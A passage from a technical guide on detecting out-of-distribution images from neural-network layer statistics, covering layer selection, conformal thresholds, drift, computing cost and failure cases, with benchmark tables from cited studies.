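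Krumpl and colleagues also compared PRISM with simpler ways of using the same kind of features. The table shows AUROC averaged over ImageNet-1k, the medical tests and the industrial tests. Mahalanobis++ scales features to unit length before computing a Mahalanobis distance.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ on the penultimate layer | 88.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ on each layer, scores averaged | 90.1% |
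| One Mahalanobis distance on the joined features | 92.8% |
| PRISM | 93.5% |
| PRISM without scaling each layer to unit length | 87.9% |

Joining the features scored 2.7 points higher than averaging the layer scores, a larger gain than the principal components and residual energy added afterwards. This is probably because the joint model includes correlations between layers and has to match the whole image to one class. A diagonal Gaussian can't model those correlations, but it can still benefit from matching the image to one class if it has class means and adds the layer scores for each class before choosing the lowest total.

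Without the unit-length step (last row), the joint model did worse than the penultimate layer alone, because layers with large activations dominate the principal components. A diagonal Gaussian already divides each statistic by its own spread, so it should depend on this step much less.

### Using every layer or evenly spaced stages

The easiest way to avoid needing known anomalies to select layers is to use every layer. Max-Simes-Fisher uses every convolutional and dense layer, but layers that don't respond to an anomaly add noise. Suppose the layers are independent and three of them each respond by two standard deviations. The sum of all the layer scores is then 3 standard deviations above its normal average if the detector uses four layers, but only 1.3 if it uses 20.

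This problem is worst for near anomalies because they may affect only the deepest layers. Haroush and colleagues tested this by giving the final layer a fixed share of the total weight in Fisher's formula. On four tests that paired CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, increasing the share from 5% to 25% raised the average AUROC from 70.0% to 75.6%, still below the 82.0% for softmax confidence. On the 18 original tests, the same change lowered the average detection rate from 96.7% to 94.2%.

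Raising the share to 50% lowered that rate to 72.2%, partly because the detector detected no anomalies in three of the CIFAR-100 tests. With so few training images per class, the p-values were coarse. Both normal and anomalous images got the lowest possible p-value in the final layer, so a threshold couldn't separate them.

Choosing evenly spaced layers, as in PRISM, reduces noise and repetition. The rule is simple enough to set before testing, and it covers depth similarly in different architectures. But it can miss a response that peaks inside a stage, and it includes shallow stages even when they don't help. On the near anomalies in SSB-hard, PRISM had an AUROC of 68.8% with a ResNet-50, compared with 75.4% for Mahalanobis++ on the penultimate layer.

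### Selecting layers with synthetic anomalies

A detector's designer can also make anomalies out of normal images and choose the layers that detect them best. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) makes these anomalies by cutting each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces.

Yu and colleagues' detector, called FeatNorm in later comparisons, measures how strongly a block of layers responds. For each channel, it sets negative activations to zero, squares the rest, adds them up and takes the square root. It then averages the results over the channels and treats a low average as a sign of an anomaly. For a feature map that is already non-negative, the channel's value is √(n(m² + s²)), the square root of its diagonal entry in the Gram matrix, so the detector combines the mean and standard deviation into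 one number. To select a block, Yu and colleagues divide each training image's value by the value of its jigsaw version, average the ratios, and choose the block with the highest average.

For each of three CIFAR-10 networks, all five trials selected the same block, which was the second-to-last in a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet and the third-to-last in a VGG11. In the networks where Yu and colleagues compared the blocks, the selected block also detected the real test anomalies best. On the Wide ResNet, the detector missed an average of 13.5% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate, less than half as many as the next best method.

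Some individual results were weaker than the averages suggest. On the ResNet-18, the detector missed 62.5% of the scenes in Places365, compared with 43.7% for an energy score from the network's output. Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to image complexity. The simple images in SVHN produced weak activation in every block except the last. Resized LSUN scenes are more complex than CIFAR-10 photographs and activated shallow blocks more strongly than normal images did. A detector that looks for weak activation in those blocks would therefore rank the LSUN scenes as especially normal, a mistake that squared z-scores avoid.

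Jigsaw images represent only one type of anomaly, in which familiar textures appear in a new arrangement, so they are likely to favour fairly deep layers whatever anomalies occur in use. The detector that scored an AUROC of 36.0% on the industrial tests used the same selection rule. That result doesn't show how good the selected blocks were, because the assumption about direction was at least partly responsible for it. Reversing the score would have given 64.0%.

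### Selecting layers by the entropy of normal scores

Meza De la Jara and colleagues select layers without making any anomalies. For each candidate set of layers, they average the layer scores of unlabelled normal images and sort the averages into the bins of a histogram. They then compute the histogram's entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_B log p_B)

where p₁ to p_B are the shares of images in the B bins. Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins. With four bins, it is 1.39 if each holds 25% of the images, and 0.59 if one holds 85% and the others 5% each. The rule chooses the set with the lowest entropy, on the reasoning that tightly clustered normal scores leave more room for anomalies to stand out. Every set includes the last layer and has at most five layers. For a network with 12 layers, this leaves 562 sets to compare.

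With CLIP's confidence scores and ImageNet-1k as normal data, selection lowered the average share of missed anomalies from 42.3% to 30.7% on one version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, and from 45.6% to 29.0% on another, ViT-B/32. On the larger ViT-L/14 it made practically no difference. On ViT-B/16, the share of missed anomalies fell from 57.3% to 25.5% for textures but rose from 37.4% to 45.6% for the scenes in SUN.

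Random sets of layers did about as well on average as sets chosen for low entropy, although their results varied much more. Much of the gain may therefore come from averaging several layers, and the entropy rule may mainly reduce the risk of a poor choice. Meza De la Jara and colleagues also found that the best sets were similar for different anomalies when the normal data was the same, but differed between normal datasets, so a set selected for one dataset shouldn't be reused for another.

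The rule can mislead because it doesn't measure how anomalies score. A score that is the same for every image has zero entropy but an AUROC of only 50%. With standardised layer scores, the rule also favours larger sets. The average of k independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√k, so the averages fall into fewer bins even if the added layers detect nothing. If the bins span the full range of the scores, one extreme normal image can widen that range enough to put nearly all the others in a single bin.

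When Rai and colleagues applied the rule to brain MRI with fewer than 1,000 normal images, varying the number of bins from 4 to 64 changed the AUROC for near anomalies by as much as 19.3 points. They therefore compute the entropy with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 bins and average the five values. The table shows AUROC in percent for two medical versions of CLIP, with sets of at most four layers.

| Model and normal data | Anomalies | Last layer only | Entropy, 16 bins | Entropy, averaged |
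|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMedCLIP, tissue slides | near | 50.5 | 29.1 | 54.6 |
| UniMedCLIP, tissue slides | far | 84.3 | 97.1 | 97.4 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain MRI | near | 55.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| UniMedCLIP, brain MRI | far | 8.6 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue slides | near | 52.7 | 32.1 | 36.4 |
| BioMedCLIP, tissue slides | far | 46.3 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| BioMedCLIP, brain MRI | near | 90.4 | 50.0 | 97.3 |
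| BioMedCLIP, brain MRI | far | 49.0 | 60.7 | 100.0 |

Averaging over bin counts mostly fixed the brain MRI results. But on tissue slides, BioMedCLIP still did worse on near anomalies with the selected layers than with the last layer alone, although the selected layers separated far anomalies almost perfectly. The entropy of the normal scores couldn't have revealed this, because it doesn't depend on which anomalies come later.

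### A selection protocol

Evenly spaced stages are a sensible default for the five-step method. The following protocol uses synthetic anomalies to check whether there is a good reason to choose other stages, without using the test anomalies.

1. List the candidates in advance. A short list might contain the evenly spaced stages, all hook points, and the last two stages. With hundreds of candidates, one of them is likely to win by luck.
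2. Divide the normal images into separate groups for fitting the Gaussians, choosing layers, setting the threshold and final testing. Put images of the same patient, product or video in the same group.
3. Make several families of synthetic anomalies from the images reserved for choosing layers. Noise and blur mostly test shallow layers, jigsaws test deeper ones, and small pasted patches test sensitivity to local defects. Real images from an unrelated source can form another family if nothing like them appears in the final test.
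4. Compute the AUROC of each candidate on each family, using the same pooling, standardisation and combination rule as the finished detector. Compare the candidates by their worst family as well as their average, so that an easy family such as noise can't decide the result.
5. Leave out one family at a time and repeat the choice. If the winner keeps changing, the choice depends on the selected anomalies, as the learned weights did in the experiment by Krumpl and colleagues, and the default is safer.
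6. Record the chosen layers and every other setting, including the direction of the score. Only then run the test anomalies, once, and report the default's result next to that of the chosen set.

If the operator changes the layers after seeing the test results, the test anomalies become selection data, and a fair estimate of the detector's performance requires new anomalies. The same applies to anomalies found after deployment. They are a valuable extra family for the next round of selection, but refitting the layer weights to them alone would fit the detector too closely to known anomalies.

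## Setting the alarm threshold

The last step, after choosing the layers and combining their scores, is to set the alarm threshold using normal images. The most reliable method is to rank each new score among the scores of held-out normal images.

### Why the chi-squared threshold fails

The Gaussian model seems to provide a threshold with no extra work. If D pooled statistics are independent and Gaussian, the sum of their squared z-scores follows a chi-squared distribution with D degrees of freedom. With 512 statistics, 5% of normal images should score above 566.

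Real statistics violate both assumptions. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, about 25% of normal images score above 566. If the statistics are independent but follow an exponential distribution, about 19% do. The average score is still 512 in both cases, so checking the average doesn't reveal the problem.

A full covariance matrix accounts for correlations, but Rippel and colleagues used one and still flagged too many normal images. Their chi-squared threshold should have flagged 4.6% of normal product photographs, but it flagged 19.3% with features from EfficientNet-B0 and 56.0% with features from the larger EfficientNet-B4. This was after they had enlarged the fitting data with altered copies of the images. Without those copies, one threshold flagged 99.8% of normal images. They attribute the errors to having too little data for so many features, a problem that should affect a diagonal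 Gaussian less.

### Why training images set the threshold too low

Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on the network's training images makes it too low, because the network and the Gaussians fit these images better than new ones.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the effect in 96 settings with images, text and documents, using a detector with nearest-neighbour scoring instead of a Gaussian. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, thresholds set on training data gave 19.4% on average, and thresholds set on held-out data gave 10.0%. Correcting the features' means closed none of the gap, while correcting both means and variances closed about 75% of it, so the variances were mostly responsible.

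Squared z-scores are sensitive to such a change. If each of the 512 independent statistics had 10% higher variance across new normal images than across the fitting images, about 46% of the new images would score above 566.

### Five sets of normal images

| Set | What it determines | Can it reuse images from an earlier set? |
|---|---|---|
| Network training | the network's weights | |
| Gaussian fit | the mean and standard deviation of each pooled statistic | yes |
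| Score rescaling | the constants for the layer scores, and any choice of layers | preferably not |
| Threshold | the alarm level | no |
| Final test | the measured false-alarm rate | no |

Reusing training images for the Gaussian fit can make the detector less sensitive, but it doesn't invalidate the threshold, because the threshold comes from the finished detector's scores on unseen images. Haroush and colleagues, for example, took the channel and layer distributions from the training images, calibrated the final score on 800 held-out images per class, and checked the result on another 200 per class. The false-alarm rates closely matched their targets. Across the 12 pairings tested this way, the detector caught an average of 98.1% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate, the same as when training images supplied all the distributions. They left out CIFAR-100 because it had too few held-out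 images per class.

The designer has to settle everything that affects the score before looking at the threshold set.

### The conformal p-value

Suppose the operator has scores from n held-out normal images, and a new image arrives. If it is also normal, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The conformal p-value expresses this rank as a probability:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1)

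The 1 in the numerator counts the new image itself. Without ties, p is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The chance that p is at most α is therefore at most α. Ties only make p larger, so they can't cause extra false alarms. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the same formula with the inequality reversed, because low scores indicate anomalies in its notation.

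With n = 999 and a target of 5%, the detector flags an image if p is at most 0.05. The numerator can then be at most 50, so at most 49 held-out scores can be at least as large as the new one. The detector therefore flags every image that scores above the 950th smallest held-out score. The average false-alarm rate is at most 5%, and exactly 5% if there are no ties.

A 5% false-alarm target needs at least 19 held-out images, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 0.05. A standard percentile function can also set the threshold slightly too low. With 99 images, the usual interpolation puts the 95th percentile just above the 94th smallest score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of about 5.9%. The conformal rule instead sets the threshold at the 95th smallest score.

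The guarantee requires the n + 1 scores to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. Independent images from a single distribution meet this condition, but video frames usually don't. For data in independent blocks, Balachandran bounds the error using an effective sample size, n² divided by the sum of the squared block lengths. By this measure, 1,000 frames from 20 videos of 50 frames each may be equivalent to only 20 independent images.

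The guaranteed false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the scores being Gaussian or on how well they separate anomalies from normal inputs. Even a detector that outputs random numbers has a 5% false-alarm rate, but it catches only 5% of anomalies. Faults in the Gaussian model therefore don't affect the guarantee, but they do reduce the share of anomalies that the detector catches.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports average false-alarm rates between 4.9% and 5.2% at a 5% target, in simulations with 250 to 2,500 calibration records.

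### How far one calibration set can miss the target

The guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Bates and colleagues show that the actual rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, ℓ is 50 and the rate's standard deviation is √(0.05 · 0.95 / 1,001), or about 0.7 percentage points.

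| Held-out images | Flag scores above the | Standard deviation of the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 95th smallest | 2.2 points |
| 999 | 950th smallest | 0.7 points |
| 9,999 | 9,500th smallest | 0.2 points |

About 8% of 999-image calibration sets give a false-alarm rate above 6%. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the theory on 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 house-number images, and the false-alarm rates closely followed the predicted Beta distribution. The layer-based detector in *A Few Large Shifts* had a false-alarm rate of 5.58% after calibration on 5,000 images, which is within the variation expected from the calibration and test samples.

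An operator who needs more certainty that the false-alarm rate will stay at or below 5% can raise the threshold. If the detector flags only scores above the 959th smallest of 999 calibration scores, the average false-alarm rate is 4.1%, and about 92% of calibration sets keep the rate within the limit. Bates and colleagues also derive stricter corrections that hold for all thresholds at once, which suit an operator who may change the target later. In their example with 1,000 images and 90% confidence, the correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

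### Any class or the predicted class

A detector that uses class means can test either whether an image comes from some known class or whether it comes from the class the network predicted. Haroush and colleagues calculate a separate p-value for each class from held-out images of that class, and prove a bound on false alarms for each of the two tests.

The detector flags an image only if its largest p-value across all classes is at most α. For a normal image, the largest p-value is at least as large as the p-value for the true class, which is at most α for no more than a fraction α of normal images. The detector therefore flags at most a fraction α of normal images, however often the network misclassifies them.

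**Predicted class.** Here the detector uses only the p-value for the predicted class. If the network is right, this is the p-value for the true class. If the network is wrong, the image may look very unusual for the predicted class, and the proof allows for an alarm every time. With accuracy A, the bound is

αA + (1 − A)

For α = 5% and an accuracy of 95%, this gives 9.75%.

The proof assumes that the limit of α also applies to the correctly classified images alone. But the held-out images include misclassified ones, so the correctly classified images could have a higher proportion of low p-values than the held-out set as a whole. The bound α + (1 − A), which is 10% in the example, holds even in this case.

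The any-class test misses more anomalies than the predicted-class test, because an image that looks strange for its predicted class can still be plausible for another. The predicted-class test also flags some ordinary misclassifications, which may be useful if the goal is to stop the system from acting on wrong answers.

The five-step method can avoid the accuracy term by treating the choice of class as part of the score. The operator calculates this complete score for every held-out image and sets one threshold from all the scores. The usual 5% guarantee then applies to normal images as a whole, but not to each class. If a class makes up 2% of normal images, the detector could flag every image in that class and still meet the 5% target.

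### When anomalies are rare

Suppose one input in 1,000 is anomalous, and the detector catches 95% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 anomalies and also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are real.

For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A threshold high enough to achieve this would also miss more anomalies, and setting it accurately takes far more data. With n held-out images and a target false-alarm rate of α, the relative spread of the actual rate is roughly 1/√(nα), so keeping the spread to 10% of a 0.1% target requires about 100,000 images.

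If inputs arrive in groups, the operator can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of alarms that are false to α. The procedure sorts the group's m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th value is at most iα/m, and flags the first i inputs. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets. Detecting rare anomalies still requires many held-out images. With 1,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, flagging only one input requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less, and therefore at least 9,999 held-out images. With 999 held-out images, the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten.

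### Drift in normal data

A new camera, a different supplier or a change of season can alter how normal images score. The old and new scores are then no longer exchangeable, and the guarantee on the false-alarm rate weakens. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds how much it weakens using the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Exceeding the threshold is one such event, so if the distance is 3 percentage points, a 5% false-alarm rate can rise to at most 8%. Drift that leaves the scores unchanged does not weaken the guarantee.

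In *A Few Large Shifts*, the false-alarm rate stayed near 5% after mild changes in brightness and contrast but rose after severe pixelation and noise.

The simplest remedy is to recalibrate on recent normal images. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) instead gives older data less weight. For a detector, the p-value becomes 1 plus the total weight of the held-out images that score at least as high as the new image, divided by 1 plus the total weight of all held-out images. If each image counts 1% less than the next newer one, the total weight can't exceed 99, so the p-value can't fall below 0.01. This rules out false-alarm targets below 1%.

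Both remedies need recent images that someone has confirmed to be normal. Using every image that raised no alarm leaves out the highest-scoring normal images, which makes the new threshold too low. After one such update, the 95th percentile of the remaining scores is only about the 90th percentile of all normal scores, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75%, and it rises further with each update.

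Balachandran proves that unlabelled data can't fully solve this problem. More high scores may mean that normal images have drifted, or that anomalies have arrived whose scores match those of the most unusual normal images. The stream of scores can be identical in both cases. Suppose a share π of the stream consists of such anomalies. The share of inputs above the old threshold is then π + α(1 − π). If drift were the real cause, all of these inputs would be normal, and the detector could flag only a share α of the stream. A detector that respects this limit can therefore catch at most

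α / (π + α(1 − π))

of the anomalies. With a 10% target and 5% anomalies, this is 69%. With a 5% target and one anomaly per 1,000 inputs, it is 98%, so the limit matters little when anomalies are rare.

An operator who is confident that anomalies make up no more than 1% of recent inputs can still set the threshold from the unlabelled stream, by flagging the highest-scoring 4.95%. Even if every flagged input were normal, they would be at most 5% of the normal inputs. Random variation in the sample requires a slightly higher threshold.

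### Scoring batches

Averaging the scores of several images helps if they all share the same problem, such as a fogged lens. The table assumes independent Gaussian scores and a 5% false-alarm rate for each test.

| Change | Detection rate, single image | Detection rate, average of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 0.5 standard deviations | 13% | 80% |
| One score in 25 rises by 5 standard deviations | nearly 100% | 26% |

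Averaging reduces the noise in the first case but weakens the signal from the one real anomaly in the second. Haroush and colleagues also point out that existing tests on groups of inputs can't identify an individual anomalous input.

The threshold for batches has to come from held-out batches. Each batch average counts as one score, so 999 images provide only 39 batches of 25. Combining the images' conformal p-values with Fisher's formula uses the data more fully, but its standard threshold assumes the p-values are independent, and these all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculate that a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes 20.5% if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set. For 25 images and a calibration set of 999, their formula gives only 5.2%.

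Counting alarms is another way to monitor a batch. A detector calibrated on 999 images should raise about 50 alarms per 1,000 normal inputs, with a standard deviation of about 10 once the uncertainty of the threshold is included. A count of 80 is strong evidence of a change. Someone still has to inspect a sample of the images to find out whether the cause is drift or an increase in anomalies.

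## Accuracy, cost and failures

In 2026, Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 post-hoc detectors on natural, medical and industrial images. None fits a diagonal Gaussian to spatial means and standard deviations, but four have enough in common with the five-step method that their accuracy suggests what to expect from it.

### Accuracy on natural, medical and industrial images

| Detector | Shared with the five-step method | Different |
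|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Gaussian fitted to spatial means | penultimate layer only, class means, full covariance matrix, no standard deviations |
| Mahalanobis++ | as above | as above, plus scaling to unit length |
| Gram matrices | several layers; each diagonal entry combines a channel's mean and standard deviation | ranges for each class instead of a Gaussian, relations between channels |
| PRISM | Gaussian fitted to spatial means from several layers | class means, full covariance matrix, residual energy, no standard deviations |

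The next table shows average AUROC in percent, with softmax confidence as a baseline. The natural images come from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k. The last column weights the three domains equally.

| Detector | Natural | Medical | Industrial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 81.5 | 57.8 | 73.1 | 70.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.8 | 83.5 | 95.3 | 86.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.2 | 84.1 | 96.1 | 89.1 |
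| Gram matrices | 87.5 | 75.1 | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| PRISM | 90.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 | 93.9 |

On medical and industrial images, all four detectors beat softmax confidence by a wide margin. On natural images, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector did slightly worse than softmax confidence because of CIFAR-100, where its AUROC was 63.8%. Scaling the features to unit length raised that figure to 80.5%.

Most of PRISM's lead comes from the medical tests, where it scored 10.8 points higher than Mahalanobis++. On industrial images the difference was only 0.4 points. Reading several layers isn't enough to produce such a gain. ATS, which also models activation statistics across layers, averaged 82.2%, and the layer ensemble averaged 89.0% even though it was calibrated with real anomalies.

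Gram matrices had the most uneven results of the four. Their average rank across 140 test sets was 6.3, the same as that of Mahalanobis++, but a few severe failures lowered their average AUROC. The worst was on PhaKIR, the endoscopy task, where their AUROC was 36.5%. On that task's near anomalies, which show similar operations with different instruments, their AUROC was 14.2%, far below chance.

The published figures don't show the cause. Any score that measures distance from normal data can fail this way if the anomalies vary less than the normal images do. Suppose a layer has 512 pooled statistics, and the anomalies have the same means as normal images but half the variance. Their squared z-scores would add up to 256 on average instead of 512, so the five-step method would also rank them as especially normal.

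On MIDOG's far anomalies, Gram matrices had an AUROC of 92.4% but an FPR95 of 95.1%. Both can be true if slightly more than 5% of the normal slides score higher than almost every anomaly. The other normal slides keep the AUROC high, but a threshold that accepts 95% of normal slides also accepts nearly all the anomalies. If the FPR95 was instead measured at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies, the misplaced group would be slightly more than 5% of the anomalies, scoring lower than almost every normal slide. Histograms of the two sets of scores would show either group.

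Results on convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers. On the industrial tests, the Mahalanobis detector scored 95.3% with a ResNet-18 and 95.1% with ConvNeXt, but 79.0% with a compact transformer. With ImageNet-1k as normal data, the score for Gram matrices fell from 85.6% with a ResNet-50 to 73.0% with Swin-T.

### Joining layers without PRISM's other steps

In *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023) tested a simpler multi-layer detector. They joined the spatial means from the end of each block and fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to each class. They also scored the same features with the local outlier factor, which compares the density of training images around the new image with the density around its neighbours. The table shows AUROC in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

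| Network | Anomalies | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, joined | Outlier factor, last layer | Outlier factor, joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | SVHN | 92.6 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| Wide ResNet | SVHN | 97.8 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 90.3 | 84.8 | 89.0 | 89.4 |
| MobileNetV2 | SVHN | 85.4 | 86.2 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
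| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100 | 86.9 | 87.0 | 85.0 | 86.8 |

The extra layers improved the outlier factor in all six tests but made the Mahalanobis score worse in three. The joined features must therefore contain useful information that the Gaussians did not always capture. Estimation error is a likely reason, because each class has only 5,000 training images. A diagonal model would avoid most of that error, but uninformative layers could still add noise to its score.

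The closest match to the five-step method's scoring rule is the diagonal model that Rippel and colleagues applied to industrial defects. It performed clearly worse than full covariance there, so the averages for Mahalanobis++ and PRISM may be better than a diagonal detector would achieve.

### Computing time and memory

Haroush and colleagues timed three kinds of statistic at every convolutional layer of MobileNet-V2, a small network for devices with limited computing power. They processed one 224 × 224 image at a time on a GeForce 2080 Ti graphics card. The network's own computation took 12.44 ms.

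| Statistic | Time per layer | Time for all layers | Relative to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel maxima with the Simes test | 0.22 ms | 11.6 ms | 0.93 |
| Mahalanobis distance on spatial means | 0.54 ms | 28.7 ms | 2.3 |
| Gram matrices with ten powers | 7.56 ms | 393.6 ms | 31.6 |

The first row's timing excludes looking up the p-values, and the second row's excludes altering the input image, which Lee and colleagues' full detector does with an extra backward and forward pass. The five-step method should take about as long as the channel maxima, since it also reduces each map to a few numbers without multiplying matrices. It computes two statistics per map instead of one, but it doesn't sort anything.

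Even the fastest statistic nearly doubled the processing time in that test. PRISM added less than 1% on a ResNet-50 when Krumpl and colleagues processed at least 16 images at once. Their baselines were softmax confidence and an optimised version of Mahalanobis++.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two groups ran their tests. PRISM uses feature maps from four places instead of every convolution, and ResNet-50 is a much larger network, so the same extra work is a smaller share of the total. Haroush and colleagues also computed the layers' statistics one after another. On a graphics card, starting a small operation can take longer than the arithmetic, and a batch spreads that startup time over many images.

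Computing the channel means and standard deviations adds negligible arithmetic. The four stage outputs of a ResNet-18 contain about 376,000 activations for a 224 × 224 image. Both statistics together take roughly four operations per activation, or 1.5 million, while the network performs about 1.8 billion multiplications and additions. The added delay could still be noticeable when images are processed one at a time, so the operator should time the detector on the device and at the batch size that will be used.

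Memory use depends mainly on the model fitted to the pooled statistics. For 1,920 statistics, a global diagonal Gaussian stores 3,840 numbers, or about 15 kilobytes in single precision. A full covariance matrix takes about 15 megabytes, and separate means for 1,000 classes take about 8 megabytes. Pooling inside the hook saves memory while the network runs, because storing the four sets of feature maps would take 1.5 megabytes per image.

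### Near anomalies that leave the statistics almost unchanged

A near anomaly may contain the same textures and parts as normal images in about the same amounts. Its channel means and standard deviations then differ little from those of normal images, so a detector that measures only this difference has little evidence of the anomaly. The table shows average AUROC in percent on the near anomalies in the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues.

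| Normal data | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Gram matrices | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 84.2 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 58.8 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 74.1 |
| ImageNet-1k | 72.5 | 76.5 | 80.9 | 72.5 | 76.1 |
| Medical, three tasks | 53.5 | 78.6 | 73.1 | 65.2 | 87.2 |
| Industrial, four tasks | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 94.3 | 91.5 |

On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence beat all four feature-based detectors. It is high when an image fits one class clearly better than the others, and an unfamiliar object made of familiar parts often fits several classes about equally well. On the medical tasks, softmax confidence performed close to chance, so it can't replace the feature-based detectors in general. But it takes almost no computation, and an operator who expects near anomalies in photographs could record it next to the anomaly score.

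On the near anomalies in endoscopy, PRISM's AUROC was 85.4%, but its FPR95 was 75.3%, which is poor under either convention.

Krumpl and colleagues also inspected the anomalies that PRISM scored as most normal. Some of the ImageNet errors come from the labels. "Cruise liner" is an anomaly class in SSB-hard, although ImageNet has the class "ocean liner", and one image labeled "black olives" shows a pizza, which is also an ImageNet class. No detector should be expected to flag such images, so the reported scores understate performance on real near anomalies.

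Other errors reflect how the normal data are divided into classes. In endoscopy, frames with little sign of an instrument tended to match the broad class of frames without instruments. In the almond task, blanched almonds are the only mostly white class, so other pale objects were harder to distinguish from normal ones. A detector with a global Gaussian doesn't use classes, but it can miss anomalies in the same way when the normal data vary widely.

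### Small defects that averaging hides

Suppose a defect raises a channel's activations by Δ at a share f of the positions, and the map's standard deviation was s before. If the defect's location has nothing to do with the existing activations, the mean rises by fΔ and the standard deviation becomes

√(s² + f(1 − f)Δ²)

The table assumes that s is 1 and Δ is 5, and that the undisturbed activations are independent and Gaussian.

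| Map | Positions affected | Rise in mean | New standard deviation | Typical maximum, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 9 | 0.014 | 1.035 | 3.5 and 6.5 |
| 7 × 7 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.22 | 2.2 and 5 |

If the mean and the standard deviation each vary by 0.1 across normal images, the defect raises their z-scores by 0.14 and 0.35 in the large map, which is too little to notice, and by about 1 and 2.2 in the small map. A small defect raises the standard deviation by about Δ/(2s) times as much as the mean, where Δ is the defect's response and s is the map's usual spread. The standard deviation is therefore the more sensitive statistic whenever Δ is more than 2s.

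One responding channel is still not enough to detect an anomaly. In the last stage of a ResNet-18, the channel's z-scores of 1 and 2.2 add about 6 to the layer score, whose standard deviation across normal images is 45 even if all 1,024 statistics are independent. About 15 channels would have to respond this strongly to raise the score by two standard deviations.

In this example, the maximum reacts far more strongly than the mean or standard deviation. In Haroush and colleagues' tests with held-out calibration data, the gap between maxima and means was largest for a DenseNet trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 images as the anomalies. When Fisher's formula combined both channels and layers, maxima detected 85.5% of the anomalies and means detected 62.1%. These anomalies were whole photographs, so the result is only indirect evidence about small defects.

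To find small defects, an operator can also divide each image into overlapping tiles and score every tile. A defect then fills more of the feature map, but each tile is another chance for a false alarm. The threshold should therefore be based on the highest tile score of each held-out normal image. Tiles also look different from whole images, so the Gaussians have to be fitted to tiles.

### Harmless changes that raise the score

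Hong and colleagues list seven factors that can make a medical image differ from the training data: imaging method, body region, view, image quality, acquisition protocol, the disease or structure shown, and patient group. They follow the principle that a detector should respond only to changes in factors that matter for the task, but channel statistics also change with factors that don't. For example, chest X-rays of the same patient taken from the front and from behind differ because of the patient's position and the shape of the beam.

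Harmless changes can produce very high scores because they often affect every channel a little. Suppose a new lamp raises all 128 pooled statistics of a layer by one standard deviation each. No single statistic looks suspicious, but the average layer score doubles from 128 to 256. This is a rise of eight of the score's standard deviations if the statistics are independent, and still 2.3 if every pair has a correlation of 0.3. An anomaly that raises one statistic by ten standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged adds only 100 to the score.

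A benchmark result can look better when changes of domain count as anomalies. The near anomalies for MIDOG are tissue slides from other domains in the same collection, so reacting to a change of domain improves a detector's score. On these slides, Gram matrices had an AUROC of 83.2%, PRISM 76.2% and the Mahalanobis detector 63.2%. In a laboratory that accepts slides from those domains, these detections would be false alarms.

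Fitting the Gaussians to images from all the expected scanners reduces false alarms but also makes the detector less sensitive. If two equally common scanners have averages two standard deviations apart, the combined variance is twice as large as for either scanner alone, so a deviation that would have added 9 to the score adds only 4.5. When the source scanner is known, using a separate Gaussian for each scanner avoids this loss of sensitivity.

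### Adversarial images

Lee and colleagues designed their 2018 Mahalanobis detector to find both unfamiliar and adversarial images. Ahuja and colleagues say it outperformed softmax confidence and ODIN on both tasks. In 2019, they tested whether more flexible Gaussians would detect attacks better.

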